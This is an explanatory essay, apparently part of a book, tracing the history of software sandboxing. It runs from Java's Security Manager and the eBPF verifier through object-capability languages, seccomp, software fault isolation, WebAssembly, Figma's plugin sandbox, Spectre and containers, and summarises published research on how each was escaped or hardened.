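Researchers at Princeton broke Java's sandbox almost at once. Their early report *Security Flaws in the HotJava Web Browser* demonstrated several attacks, and *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) extended the work to Netscape's browser. Some flaws were simple oversights. For example, HotJava kept its network settings in public variables, so an applet could redirect the user's web traffic through an attacker's machine. Applets were also supposed to connect only to the server they came from, but the check relied on address information that an attacker could supply. The most serious attack let an applet take control of how the runtime matched names to classes, which broke type safety and exposed the Security Manager's private variables.

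Dean and colleagues compared the Security Manager with the three classic requirements for a component that checks permissions: the system must always call it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and someone must be able to verify it. They found weaknesses in all three. If a library programmer forgot to insert a check, the operation went ahead, so in practice the sandbox worked like a denylist. They also found that Java lacked a formal statement of its security policy and a small set of components that had to be correct for the system to be secure.

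Twenty years later, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues looked for patterns in the attacks for their paper *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*. They collected 87 public exploits for flaws catalogued between 2003 and 2013. They discarded those they couldn't get to work, cut the rest down to the essential code and merged duplicates, which left 61. Of these, 56 escaped the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two made the system unusable. Nine weaknesses recurred, and many exploits combined several of them.

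| Weakness | Exploits using it (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Use of restricted classes, library internals that applications may not touch | 32 |
| Loading of classes that should be out of reach | 31 |
| Creation of a new class with full permissions | 31 |
| Access to private methods and variables through reflection, Java's form of introspection | 28 |
| Confused deputies | 22 |
| Methods that behave differently depending on their direct caller | 22 |
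| Method handles, a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Rebuilding objects from stored data, or confusing one type of object with another | 9 |
| Running the attacker's code with full privileges | 7 |

Of the 61 exploits, 28 needed only a single flaw, 31 obtained a restricted class and used its powers, generally in several steps, and two gained access to private parts of the library and used them to disable the checks. Over a third of the exploits paired a confused deputy with a method that trusted its direct caller, and Holzinger and colleagues concluded that changing a few such methods would have stopped 22 of the 61. Only four exploits abused code that had explicitly raised its privileges. The researchers take this as a sign that privileges are easier to control when code must raise them explicitly, though they say this needs further study. The proportions may not hold for Java attacks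 in general, because 52 of the original 87 exploits came from one research company, Security Explorations.

The study also found that vendors often fixed the flaw an exploit used but not its underlying cause. Attackers could then replace the blocked step with a similar one. One exploit from 2013 against Java 7 still worked, with minor changes, on a much later release of Java 8. In another case, Security Explorations reported several confused deputies. After the vendor released a fix, Security Explorations got three of its four exploits working again with slight changes. The maintainers of vm2 had the same experience with their patches.

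These weaknesses mattered in practice. Java accounted for 87% of web exploits in 2013 and 91% in 2014, according to Cisco figures that Holzinger and colleagues cite in their later paper.

### Policies that nobody could write

Oracle, which had taken over Java from Sun, dropped the browser plugin for applets from its own release in 2018. This removed the Security Manager's main purpose. It could still limit the damage from accidental flaws in code a company chose to run, but very few companies used it for that. Mullan blames slow checks and, above all, the difficulty of writing a policy.

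Suppose a developer wants an application to read files from one directory only. Granting that permission is not enough, because once the Security Manager is on, it also blocks everything else the application does that needs a permission, such as writing files. The developer has to find and list all of it. The policy language had no way to say "everything except reading files". Libraries made the task harder. Since every caller on the stack needed the permission, an application had to hold all the permissions its libraries used, unless the libraries' authors had carefully vouched for each action. The easiest way out was to grant everything. (People who write policies for AI agents face a similar temptation.)

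Java's maintainers had to maintain the Security Manager whether or not anyone switched it on. Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, count more than 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and more than 1,200 that had to raise their own permissions. Even getting the local time needed special treatment, because the library reads a time-zone file to find it and the application might not have permission to read files. The maintainers had to review every change to these methods and design every new feature with the Security Manager in mind. They had written about 4,000 tests for it and expected to delete more than 50,000 lines of code when they removed it.

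Java's maintainers deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 in 2021, so it still worked but produced warnings. In Java 24 they permanently disabled it without offering a replacement, and a program that tries to switch it on at startup now stops with an error. Mullan and Buckley advise developers to confine Java programs as they would any others, with containers, virtual machines or operating system limits such as Linux's seccomp, which restricts the system calls a process can make. They say these tools are widely used and relatively easy to learn.

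The maintainers also argued that the Security Manager addressed the wrong threats. Most current attacks on Java programs use malicious data rather than malicious code. According to Mullan, the Security Manager could not protect against 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of flaw on a 2020 industry list, or against speculative-execution attacks, which exploit the design of processors. Microsoft had already dropped a similar system from .NET.

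The evidence that few applications used the Security Manager is fairly good but incomplete. Mullan and Buckley say that, in their experience, most of the few applications that enabled it granted all permissions to their code. They also report hardly any public discussion of the warnings in Java 17. Several well-known projects, including the web server Tomcat, have since dropped support for the Security Manager, but they did so after learning that it would be removed.

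### The argument over its removal

Peter Firmstone, an Australian developer who had built tools for the Security Manager, was the most persistent critic of its removal. He argues in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* that removal lets every library run with the full permissions of its process. Most Java programs include libraries that other people wrote. With a good Security Manager policy, a flawed or malicious library could not read the user's files or send data to a stranger, even if the rest of the program could do both. A container can't restrict one library this way because it applies the same limits to everything inside the process.

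Firmstone agreed that policies were very hard to write by hand and that the standard implementation was slow, but considered both problems solved. One of his tools recorded the permissions a program used as it ran, and another replaced the slow part of the Security Manager. Foojay's *JEP 411* (2021), an article that promotes the same tools, says that recording permissions this way produces about 1,000 lines of policy for a program of 250,000 lines. It compares the maintainers' approach to a castle and moat with no defences inside the walls. It also questions the evidence of low use, because companies and armies with secure systems rarely talk about them, and suggests a public consultation of at least a year.

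Automatic recording makes the policy easier to write, but the policy may still be wrong. It includes whatever the program did during the recording, even things a library should not have done, so someone still has to read the policy and remove the excess, as Firmstone says. It also omits permissions that the program rarely needs, such as in an emergency, unless a test happens to use them.

Ron Pressler, a Java developer at Oracle, answered Firmstone on the project's mailing list. Pressler (2021), in *JEP411*, said the question was whether the feature's total benefit outweighed its drawbacks, and that Firmstone was really proposing a new project to redesign it. In a later message, he accepted the principle of least privilege but doubted that applying it to individual classes was worthwhile. He wrote that extra measures would add security, but that the maintainers had to choose, as if between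 a fence with cameras around a building and locks on all the doors inside. Removal would do little harm because even the most security-critical applications hardly ever installed the Security Manager.

Firmstone replied that in practice nobody assigned permissions class by class, and that a server with many users would now need a separate process for each user. Pressler answered that very few applications used the Security Manager to separate users. Neither disputed that Java was losing a form of protection, but they disagreed about whether enough people would ever use it to justify the work. Pressler had the stronger case, because adoption had been low for 25 years.

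Firmstone also thought that Sun had made its mistake at the beginning. In the exchange that Pressler quotes, he wrote that if Java's developers had been serious about applets, they would have designed a subset of the language for them, without features such as XML and serialization.

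## Languages designed with less power or less authority

Firmstone's alternative was to confine code through the design of the language. A designer can limit what the language can compute, so that certain programs cannot be written in it. Or the designer can keep the language's full computing power but start each program with no authority, so that it can use files, networks and other resources only if it is given access to them.

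### A filter that always halts

In the early 1990s, a network monitoring tool on a Unix machine ran as an ordinary process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, had to copy packets to the tool, which then discarded most of them. In *The BSD Packet Filter*, McCanne and Jacobson (1992) described a faster method called BPF, in which the tool sends the kernel a small program that selects the packets it needs, and the kernel runs that program on every packet that arrives. This puts a user's code inside the most privileged part of the machine, where a serious fault could crash the whole machine.

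A BPF program can express only a function that takes a packet and returns how many bytes of it to keep. It has two registers and a little scratch memory. Its instructions load numbers from the packet, do arithmetic on them, compare the result with a constant and jump, or return an answer. A filter that keeps only Internet Protocol packets takes four instructions. It loads the packet's type field, compares it with the number for that protocol, and returns a nonzero value or zero. No instruction opens a file or changes the packet. If an instruction would read past the end of the packet, the kernel stops the filter and discards the packet. Division by zero also ends the filter.

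Every BPF program halts because its jumps form an acyclic graph, in which no path leads back to an earlier instruction. Each instruction runs at most once, so a filter of *n* instructions finishes within *n* steps. McCanne and Jacobson chose this structure for speed, because an older filter based on expression trees repeated work. The language is still general enough for packet filtering because it treats a packet as a string of bytes, whatever the protocol. A new protocol therefore needs new filters but no change to the kernel.

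### eBPF and its verifier

In 2013, Alexei Starovoitov proposed a much more powerful successor to the Berkeley Packet Filter for Linux, now called eBPF. Its programs can trace what the kernel is doing, rewrite packets and enforce security rules. They can also call kernel functions called helpers and keep data between runs in tables called maps. These abilities gave eBPF programs more authority as well as more computing power, so a program's structure was no longer enough to show that it was harmless. The kernel therefore runs a verifier on each program before loading it.

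The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps for checking a program. The verifier first checks the program's jumps for loops and unreachable instructions. It then simulates every instruction along all possible paths, tracking what each register might contain. If a program adds two pointers (memory addresses), for instance, the verifier marks the result as a plain number, which the program can't use as an address.

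Programmers wanted more than these rules allowed. According to eBPF Docs, the verifier rejected every loop until version 5.3 of Linux, so compilers had to write out a loop's body once for each repetition. The verifier now accepts a loop if it can establish a maximum number of repetitions, but it checks every one. A loop of 20 instructions that runs 100 times therefore uses up several thousand instructions of the verifier's limit. Notes from bpfconf (2019), a meeting of kernel developers, record that Starovoitov had raised that limit to one million.

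The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes *u* bytes, where 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 800, and the program limits the second to 800 − *u* bytes, so both always fit. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each quantity and doesn't track how they are related. It adds the range for the second record's starting point, [0, 800], to the range for its length, also [0, 800], gets [0, 1600], and rejects the program. The programmer then has to find out why, and the error message may not help much, because it marks where the verifier stopped, which can be far from the line that caused the problem (*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, 2026).

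Each new feature and repair has made the verifier longer. By Linux 6.11 it had more than 22,000 lines, 11 times its original length, according to Huang, Sampson and colleagues in *SoK*. The helpers mostly do no safety checks of their own, because their developers relied on the verifier to do them. If the verifier wrongly accepts a program, nothing later is likely to stop it from corrupting the kernel's memory. Huang and colleagues studied memory-safety flaws from 2024 and found incorrect checks, missing checks, and flaws in the helpers, which the verifier doesn't examine. An older flaw came from an optimisation. To save time, the verifier skips paths that look equivalent to those it has already checked, and it had failed to track a dependency that made two paths different.

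In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected 2,766 eBPF flaws from 2016 to 2025, the largest count so far. They attribute 520 to the verifier, 222 to the compiler that turns approved programs into machine code, and 1,851 to the runtime, which includes the helpers and maps. Most of these records are fixes in the kernel's history, and only 197 come from the public vulnerability database, so the total is not a count of escapes. Still, the breakdown suggests that the authority eBPF gained led to more flaws than the difficulty of checking its programs did.

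Chen and colleagues examine one case that closely resembles the failures of vm2. Some helpers return a pointer that may be null, and a program must not do arithmetic on that pointer before checking whether it is null. The verifier enforced this rule with a list of pointer types on which it forbade arithmetic. The kernel's developers added a new pointer type but did not put it on the list. An attacker could then make the verifier's record of a value differ from the real value, and use the difference to read and write memory at will.

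Researchers have tried to reduce how much the verifier has to work out. In one scheme, an outside program supplies a mathematical proof that the unsafe case can't happen, and the kernel only checks the proof. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, but the checker still took about 5,000 lines of C, in which Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. It accepted some proof steps without checking them, and they showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program accepted. Their replacement, Keel, is faster and has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Its trusted computing base still includes the eBPF verifier, which has to state correctly what needs proving. *BeePL* (2025) changes the language instead, proposing a type-safe one for kernel extensions because C's type system cannot establish that a program terminates or uses memory safely.

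Even a perfect verifier would enforce only its own policy. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bug in programs that the verifier accepts. One real program let a user make the kernel leak leftover data from its memory. The verifier accepted it because its rules for tracing programs allow such reads.

### Who may load an eBPF program

For some years, ordinary users could load two of the 32 types of eBPF program, both limited to reading and dropping packets. *BPF and security* (Edge, 2023) reports a talk in which Starovoitov explained how this ended. In 2017 Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero used BPF code to demonstrate speculative-execution attacks. Horn also reported eight bugs in the verifier, some of which let a program read and write any of the kernel's memory, according to LWN's *Privilege escalation via eBPF in Linux 4.9 and beyond*. The developers extended the verifier to simulate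 speculative execution, but new variants of the attack kept appearing. Eventually they added a setting, on by default, that keeps unprivileged users from loading eBPF programs. Starovoitov said that the two types had fewer than five users.

Ubuntu adopted the same default because of the many security issues found over the years, as Cascardo explained in *Disable unprivileged BPF by default*. In 2025 Solar Designer asked on a private list for Linux distributions whether any still exposed eBPF to unprivileged users, and nobody said yes (*Linux kernel*). Huang and colleagues write that many vendors still depend on unprivileged eBPF, and they include the networking product Cilium among them. This is hard to reconcile with Starovoitov's account, because the two permitted types could do so little.

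With the default in place, a flaw in the verifier matters less. Red Hat rated one from 2026 as only moderate because its main Linux product restricts eBPF to the administrator (Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081*). But the restriction means that the kernel no longer relies on the verifier alone for protection against untrusted users, which was the difficult part of what the verifier had to do. Starovoitov would like people to treat verifier bugs as ordinary bugs that might crash the machine, like those in any other kernel extension. A reader of Edge's article objected that the verifier either is a security boundary or isn't, and that if it isn't, a locked-down kernel should refuse eBPF programs it cannot authenticate.

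The original BPF language, known as classic BPF, remains open to ordinary users, and both the network monitor tcpdump and seccomp use it. On the last day of 2025 a Google engineer, Żenczykowski, in *[PATCH bpf] bpf*, proposed a switch that would block the loading of all new eBPF programs, and doubted that the verifier would ever be completely secure. The switch would have left classic BPF alone, partly because too much depends on it and partly because experience had shown it to be "much less dangerous (mainly due to being much simpler)". Starovoitov rejected the patch, saying that existing controls could do the job. Comparing the two languages doesn't isolate the effect of computing power, since eBPF also has more authority and more people attacking it. But the developers most familiar with both languages have closed only eBPF to ordinary users.

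### Input that acts as a program

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others generalized from cases like this to an argument they called language-theoretic security. Any software that reads input changes its internal state as it reads, and the sender chooses the input. The sender is therefore programming the receiver in a small way, even if both think of the message as data. The more complicated the format, the more the sender can make the receiver do, and the harder it is to work out what that includes.

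They recommend choosing the least powerful input language that does the job, writing down its grammar, and checking the whole input against that grammar before acting on any of it. Formal language theory gives "least powerful" an exact meaning. The weakest common class, the regular languages, covers formats that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, such as dates. Context-free languages add nesting, such as brackets within brackets. The most powerful languages, called Turing-complete, can express any computation.

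This ranking matters in practice because two programs often have to read the same message, and security suffers if they read it differently. An algorithm can decide whether two regular grammars accept exactly the same inputs, but no algorithm can do this for context-free grammars in general. *PKI Layer Cake* (2010), by Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman, showed that an authority issuing a website's security certificate and the browser checking it could find different names in the same certificate.

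The same researchers popularised the term "weird machine" for a computer that someone builds out of another program's features or faults, and that the program's designers did not plan. Tom Wildenhain's *On the Turing Completeness of MS PowerPoint* (2017) describes a harmless example, a working model of a Turing machine (a simple theoretical model of a general-purpose computer) made from slide animations and clickable shapes. A person has to keep clicking to make it run. Microsoft had added the animation features only to make presentations livelier. An attacker can similarly build a computer out of a program's faults, and the victim's software then carries out the attacker's computation.

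A restaurant could apply the advice by taking orders through a form with a menu and a two-digit box for quantities. The form accepts a regular language that doesn't include an order for 18,000 cups of water. A chat window accepts any text, and its language model has learned to respond to most of it. However, customers using the form can't ask for anything its designer left out, and companies often want a chatbot so that customers can make such requests.

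### Authority that travels by reference

Even a program with full computing power can do little harm if it can't reach anything worth harming. In most languages, a program can reach a great deal by name. For example, any Python library can import the file module and open any file its user is allowed to open. Hardy's preferred remedy is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Such a reference is called a capability if no program can forge it.

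In an object-capability language, a piece of code can affect the world only through the ordinary object references it holds. It can have a reference from the start, get one by creating a new object, or receive one from code that already holds it and can already reach the recipient. Mark Miller, whose thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) gives the standard account, summed this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no path between them can never connect by themselves.

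Suppose an application uses somebody else's logging library. The application opens one file and creates an object, *log*, whose only method adds a line to the end of that file. It then starts the library and passes it only *log*. The library can write nonsense to the log or fill up the disk, but it can't read the log, erase earlier lines, open a different file or send anything over the network, because it has no reference that would let it. It could pass *log* to another library, which could then add lines too. To be able to withdraw access later, the application can instead pass an intermediate object that forwards each call to *log* until the application switches it off.

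The policy is the list of things the application passed to the library. Anyone reading the program can see that list, and nobody had to write a separate policy file. Passing references this way also avoids the confused deputy problem, since a customer who can't write to the billing file has no reference to it and so can't pass one to the compiler.

This works only if the language prevents programs from turning a number into a reference, has no global variables through which one piece of code can pass something to another unnoticed, and lets *log* hide the open file inside itself. Standard Python fails the last condition because of introspection.

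### From Safe-Tcl to Hardened JavaScript

Nathaniel Borenstein and Marshall Rose created Safe-Tcl in the early 1990s so that email messages could contain programs. John Ousterhout, Jacob Levy and Brent Welch described a later version in *The Safe-Tcl Security Model* (1997). In that version, a trusted interpreter creates a second interpreter, without the dangerous commands, to run untrusted code. It can then add substitutes that call checking procedures in the trusted interpreter. Pysandbox also removed dangerous features, but this approach suited Tcl much better. A Tcl program does everything through commands, and its values behave as strings, so untrusted code has no links between objects that it could follow to recover a missing command.

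Ousterhout and colleagues warned that two safe policies may be unsafe together. A program can safely have permission to read from machines inside a company's firewall or to talk to anyone outside it, but a program with both permissions can leak the company's data. Safe-Tcl therefore let each untrusted program use only one policy.

Joe-E is close to the restricted Java that Firmstone wished Sun had made. Adrian Mettler, David Wagner and Tyler Close presented it in *Joe-E* (2010). Every Joe-E program is also a Java program, but a checker rejects code that uses certain features, such as global variables whose contents can change. It also permits only library methods that the designers had reviewed. Ordinary Java can make a file object from any file name, which creates authority from a string. Joe-E forbids that, so a class can use a file only if another part of the program has passed it a file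 object.

JavaScript was harder to restrict, but people had a strong reason to try because web pages often mix code from several companies. Google's Caja rewrote untrusted JavaScript into a safer form before running it. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Sergio Maffeis, John Mitchell and Ankur Taly defined capability safety for programming languages mathematically. They proved that programs in a capability-safe language can't interfere with one another if they start with suitably separate capabilities, and that a subset of JavaScript based on Caja is capability-safe. The proof did not cover the code that Google ran. Google archived Caja in 2021, saying that it had not kept up with research on web security and had several reported vulnerabilities.

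Douglas Crockford's ADsafe was meant for advertisements. A checker rejected any advertisement that used dangerous features of JavaScript, and the rest could reach the page only through a single library. In 2011, Taly and colleagues built a tool that could prove whether code could get around such a library, and it found a hole in ADsafe that many close readers of the library had missed. After the hole was repaired, the tool verified the library. In the same year, Joe Gibbs Politz and colleagues also found several bugs using a different method. These results are evidence for the approach as well as against it, because nothing in pysandbox or vm2 was ever small enough for anyone to attempt such a proof.

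Hardened JavaScript is the current descendant of this work, and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses it to confine code from other developers. Hardened JavaScript first freezes the language's built-in objects, so that no program can alter them for the others. It then runs each untrusted program in a compartment, where the only powerful objects are those the host supplies. Compartments can safely share the frozen objects, so they need fewer wrappers than vm2 did.

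The library has still had security holes. In 2023 its maintainers disclosed that code in a compartment could reach the host's module loader even if the host had given it nothing. Standard JavaScript engines offer no way to turn off one kind of import expression, so the library searched the program's text for it, and the search missed one way of writing it. The flaw was in this denylist, not in the object-capability design, and the maintainers needed the denylist because JavaScript was not designed for confining code.

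### What the designs cost and what they leave open

Existing code rarely works in these languages unchanged. A library that opens files by name has to be rewritten to take the files from its callers, which then have to change too. Some JavaScript libraries add functions to the built-in objects, which fails once those objects are frozen. Someone must also review the standard library method by method, as Joe-E's designers did with Java's, to find the methods that give code authority it was never passed.

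The guarantee also depends on which references people hand out. If the programmer who wrote *log* carelessly gave it a property that leads to the application's folder, the logging library could use everything in the folder without breaking any rule of the language. A proof that a language is capability-safe doesn't cover this mistake, because it takes the initial references as given.

Secrets can leak without any reference, because a program with an accurate clock can read some of Lampson's covert channels by timing its own work. Hardened JavaScript makes this harder by withholding the current time from compartments by default, but a host makes it possible again if it supplies a clock or anything else that changes at a steady rate. Limiting a program's authority also does not limit how much it computes. A Joe-E program can loop forever or use up the machine's memory, which a classic BPF filter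 cannot do.

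## Isolation from outside the interpreter

Untrusted Python code can follow any reference it finds and may even take over its interpreter, but like any ordinary program, it can open a file only by making a system call to the kernel. Limits on system calls work the same way for every language, so developers can leave the language intact and confine the process that runs it. Stinner recommended this when he gave up on pysandbox, and so did Java's maintainers when they withdrew their own sandbox.

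A process is a running program with its own address space, the range of memory it can use. The kernel sets up the processor's memory hardware so that one process can't access another's memory. The application and the untrusted code run in separate processes and exchange messages.

### System-call filters

Separate processes protect the application's memory but not the user's files, because a process normally has all the rights of the user who started it. Seccomp, which Linux gained in 2005, takes most of those rights away. Originally, a process that switched it on could do little more than read and write files it had already opened, and exit. The kernel killed the process if it tried anything else. Those few operations are enough for pure calculation, but most interpreters need others, if only to get extra memory.

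In 2012 Linux's developers let programs supply their own filters, written in classic BPF, a packet-filtering language whose programs always halt. The kernel runs the filter on every system call, giving it the call's number and arguments. Depending on the filter's result, the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or ends the process. A process can't remove a filter it has installed, and any process it starts inherits the filter.

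The filter receives the arguments only as numbers. When a program opens a file, the argument is the memory address that holds the file's name, and the filter can't read that memory. So it can forbid opening files in general but can't forbid opening a particular file. Usually, a trusted process opens the permitted files and passes them to the confined program already open, much as an object-capability program passes references.

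A system-call filter works only if the filter is right and the kernel correctly carries out every call it allows. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, though any one machine runs only part of it. The filter reduces how much of that code an attacker can reach, because a process can't exploit a flaw in a system call it can't make. As with a Java security policy, whoever writes the filter has to know what the program and all its libraries need. But Linux has only a few hundred system calls, and most change slowly.

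### PyPy's outer controller

PyPy, the alternative Python implementation that Stinner pointed to, moves the decision from the kernel to an ordinary program. PyPy's documentation describes a special build of the interpreter that can only write to its output and read from its input. When Python code tries to open a file, the interpreter writes the operation's name and arguments to its output, then waits. A separate program, the controller, reads the request and decides what to answer.

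The controller can refuse a request, carry it out, or return a made-up result. In the demonstration version, the untrusted code gets a file system that exists only inside the controller. The controller also makes up the numbers that stand for open files, so they give no access to real files.

PyPy is written in RPython, a restricted form of Python that a tool translates into C. During translation, the tool replaces every call to an outside function with code that sends a request to the controller, so PyPy's developers did not have to find dangerous functions one at a time, as Stinner had. They also used the tool successfully on a JavaScript interpreter.

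The trusted computing base includes the controller and the translation tool. If the tool produced C code with a memory error, an attacker might take over the process and make real system calls. PyPy's developers consider this unlikely, and argue that their tool is less code to trust than CPython, which people can crash in many obscure ways. A seccomp filter around the process would add protection if the developers are wrong.

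The design was secure in theory, but few people seem to have wanted it enough to maintain it. Most built-in modules did not work, and the documentation now labels that version old and unmaintained. *Sandbox 2* (Gonzalez, 2019) quotes PyPy developer Armin Rigo's announcement of a replacement whose requests look like system calls. To write to a file, for example, the interpreter sends two numbers and a memory address, and the controller fetches the data from the interpreter's memory. One build can therefore pass on every kind of system call, and each controller chooses which to support. Rigo acknowledged that this gave the controller more responsibility. The new design reminded Gonzalez of gVisor, a Google program that answers system calls from untrusted software so that the Linux kernel handles fewer of them directly.

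### Software fault isolation

Calls between processes are slow because the kernel has to copy the data and switch address spaces. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) estimated that such a call often took 100 to 1,000 times as long as a call within a single process. This was a serious problem for programs such as the POSTGRES database, which let users add data types whose code the database might call constantly.

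Their alternative keeps the untrusted module in the application's process but rewrites its machine code so that it can't write or jump outside its own region of memory. All the addresses in a region start with the same bits. Before each write or jump whose target might lie elsewhere, the rewriting tool inserts two instructions that replace the target's leading bits with the region's own. If *a* is the address, *m* a mask that clears the leading bits and *s* the bits that identify the region, the program uses the address

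(*a* AND *m*) OR *s*.

In decimal terms, if a module's region runs from 7000 to 7999, a write aimed at 3125 lands at 7125. The module can corrupt its own data but not another module's. It can't escape by jumping past the inserted instructions, because the write takes its address from a register that only those instructions can change, and that register always holds an address inside the region.

The rewritten programs ran 4% slower on average in Wahbe and colleagues' tests, and calls between modules were more than ten times as fast as calls between address spaces in any existing system. In a POSTGRES benchmark, the method cut the overhead of isolation by more than two thirds. But the 4% figure covers protection only against writes and jumps. Preventing a module from reading the application's data slows programs further. A module could also use system calls to close or delete files that the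 rest of the application needed, so the prototype made modules send such requests to trusted code that decided whether to allow them.

A simple program can check whether machine code follows the pattern and reject it if it doesn't. The rewriting tool can therefore stay outside the trusted computing base.

Google used this idea in Native Client, which ran untrusted machine code inside web pages. On x86 processors, the kind in most personal computers, instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. An attacker could hide a forbidden instruction inside a harmless one and jump into its middle. *Native Client* describes how the system prevented this by requiring compilers to arrange code in 32-byte blocks, with no instruction spanning two blocks. Jumps to computed addresses could land only at the start of a block. A checker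 could then find every instruction the program might run and reject the program if any was unsafe, such as one that makes a system call.

The checker was fewer than 600 statements of C, small enough to review thoroughly. Its developers still found critical defects when they first tested it with randomly altered programs. They also found sequences of instructions that made some processors hang until someone switched the machine off, so they restricted the permitted instructions further. Because they assumed that operating systems have flaws too, they put a system-call filter around the whole process.

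Google invited outsiders to attack Native Client in 2009, and they found bugs. The Register (2011) reports that Greg Morrisett, a computer scientist who had worked on the technique for x86, was particularly worried about the checker but called the system "pretty robust" by then. Native Client added about 5% to running time.

### WebAssembly

Native Client programs ran only on the type of processor they were compiled for, and browser makers other than Google never adopted the system. In 2017 the major browsers began to support WebAssembly, which each browser can translate for the processor it runs on, and Google announced that it would retire Native Client's web platform in favour of WebAssembly.

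A WebAssembly module normally keeps its data in a linear memory, an array of bytes with a known size. An address is a position in that array, counted from zero, and the engine stops the program if it tries to read or write past the end. The module's instructions and the record of where each function should return are stored elsewhere, so a program can't overwrite them. The format has no instruction for opening a file or contacting a server. A module can call only its own functions and the ones on its list of imports, which the host has to supply when it starts the module, so a module that is given no functions can only calculate.

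WebAssembly confines a program to a bounded region of memory and gives it only the authority its host passes to it. A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still corrupt its own data through a memory error, and an attacker may exploit that error to misuse any functions the host has supplied.

The engine that checks WebAssembly modules and translates them into machine code must be correct. WebAssembly's trusted computing base is therefore larger than Native Client's in one respect. Native Client checked the final machine code, so nobody had to trust the compiler. Browsers translate WebAssembly after checking it, and a faulty translation can leave out a limit that the original module obeyed.

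### Figma's change of sandbox

Figma, a design tool that runs in the browser, tried several of these approaches when it added plugins by outside developers in 2019. Its engineers wanted plugins to be able to edit the user's document without getting control of the page. Figma's *How to build a plugin system on the web* describes three attempts.

The engineers first put each plugin in an iframe, a web page inside another page. The browser isolates the iframe, so the plugin can communicate with the surrounding page only by exchanging messages. The engineers spent about a month on this approach and invited testers. Designers who knew a little JavaScript struggled with code that had to wait for replies. Plugins also needed a copy of the document, and preparing and sending a copy of one very large Microsoft file took 14 seconds, far too long for a plugin that swaps two shapes.

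The next design ran each plugin in Duktape, a small JavaScript interpreter that the engineers had compiled to WebAssembly. The browser already had a much faster JavaScript engine, but Duktape had no functions for reaching the network or the page, so the engineers didn't need to hide any from the plugin. They got this design working, then found another they preferred.

The Realms shim was a library by Agoric, whose developers also worked on Hardened JavaScript. It ran plugins in the browser's own engine but gave them a fresh set of JavaScript's basic objects and hid the page's global variables. Plugins ran at full speed, and the browser's debugging tools worked. Figma's engineers thought the shim was safe because it used an allowlist and was small enough to audit. They knew that even a logging function could let a plugin escape if they passed it in without precautions, so they wrapped such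 functions carefully.

On 14 September 2019, soon after the launch, someone published a flaw in the Realms shim, and reports of more followed in private. Each flaw could cause the library to treat an object from outside the sandbox as one from inside, or the reverse. vm2 has the same weakness. Agoric fixed the flaws quickly, but on 16 September Figma began work on a replacement, which it shipped nine days later. Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) explains that plugins now run in QuickJS, another interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Objects inside and outside the sandbox have such different forms in memory that the software can't treat one as the other.

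Figma found no sign that any plugin had exploited the flaws. It kept the new design even after Agoric fixed the old one, accepting that some plugins would run more slowly. QuickJS is a C program and may have memory errors, but a plugin that exploited one would still be inside the WebAssembly boundary. Isolation therefore depends on the browser's WebAssembly engine and the functions Figma gives to plugins. A plugin can still freeze the page, because it runs on the same thread as the rest of Figma. The company accepted this from the start because plugins run only when a user asks for them.

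### Spectre and the limits of language rules

In January 2018 several groups of researchers, including Paul Kocher and Jann Horn, disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a technique in fast processors called speculative execution. A processor can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from memory, so when it reaches a decision that depends on data it is still waiting for, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and goes back.

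Discarding the results doesn't remove every trace of the work. Suppose a web page's program tries to read item 5,000 from a list of ten. The check that JavaScript requires will fail, but the processor may have predicted that it would pass and already read whatever was stored there in memory, such as part of a password. The program never receives the value, but the read can change which data is in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The program can detect this change by timing its own later reads. Repeating this many times can reveal a secret piece by piece.

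The program has obeyed every rule of the language. The language's designers promised that a program can't obtain a value it has no right to, but they assumed that work the processor discards has no effects. Lampson had warned in 1973 that a program can pick up signals by observing how busy a machine is, but his examples required a service written to leak data. Spectre lets an attacker extract secrets from correct code written by an honest author.

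Browser makers first made their clocks less precise and had their JavaScript compilers add protective instructions. Ross McIlroy and other developers of Chrome's JavaScript engine concluded in *Spectre Is Here to Stay* (2019) that neither was enough. Coarser clocks only slowed the leak, and the extra instructions reduced performance without stopping every variant of the attack. They argued that, on the processors of the time, a language could not protect secrets from untrusted code in the same address space. The same limit applied to software fault isolation and WebAssembly.

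The remedy was to keep secrets in a separate process. Chrome's developers had already spent years on Site Isolation, which gives each website its own process, mainly to contain bugs in the browser. They turned it on for nearly all desktop users in 2018, which increased memory use by roughly a tenth, and Firefox followed in 2021. Even if a page can read everything in its process, most of that data is then its own. Separate processes are not a complete defence. Meltdown, a related attack disclosed at the same time, let programs on many processors read the kernel's memory, and operating system developers had to rearrange that memory to stop it.

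### Containers and virtual machines

Companies that run other people's code usually confine a whole program together with its libraries and files. A container is a group of Linux processes with its own files, network connections and process list, and with caps on memory and processor time. Containers share the host's kernel, so they start quickly and use few resources, but their security depends on that kernel and on the software that sets them up. Docker, the best-known container software, by default adds a seccomp filter that blocks several dozen system calls.

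Sharing a kernel has often been a problem. In 2016 Phil Oester discovered attackers using a Linux flaw, later named Dirty COW, that had existed for nine years. By running two operations at almost the same moment, a program could change memory it was only supposed to read. Researchers showed that code in a correctly configured container could use the flaw to take over the host.

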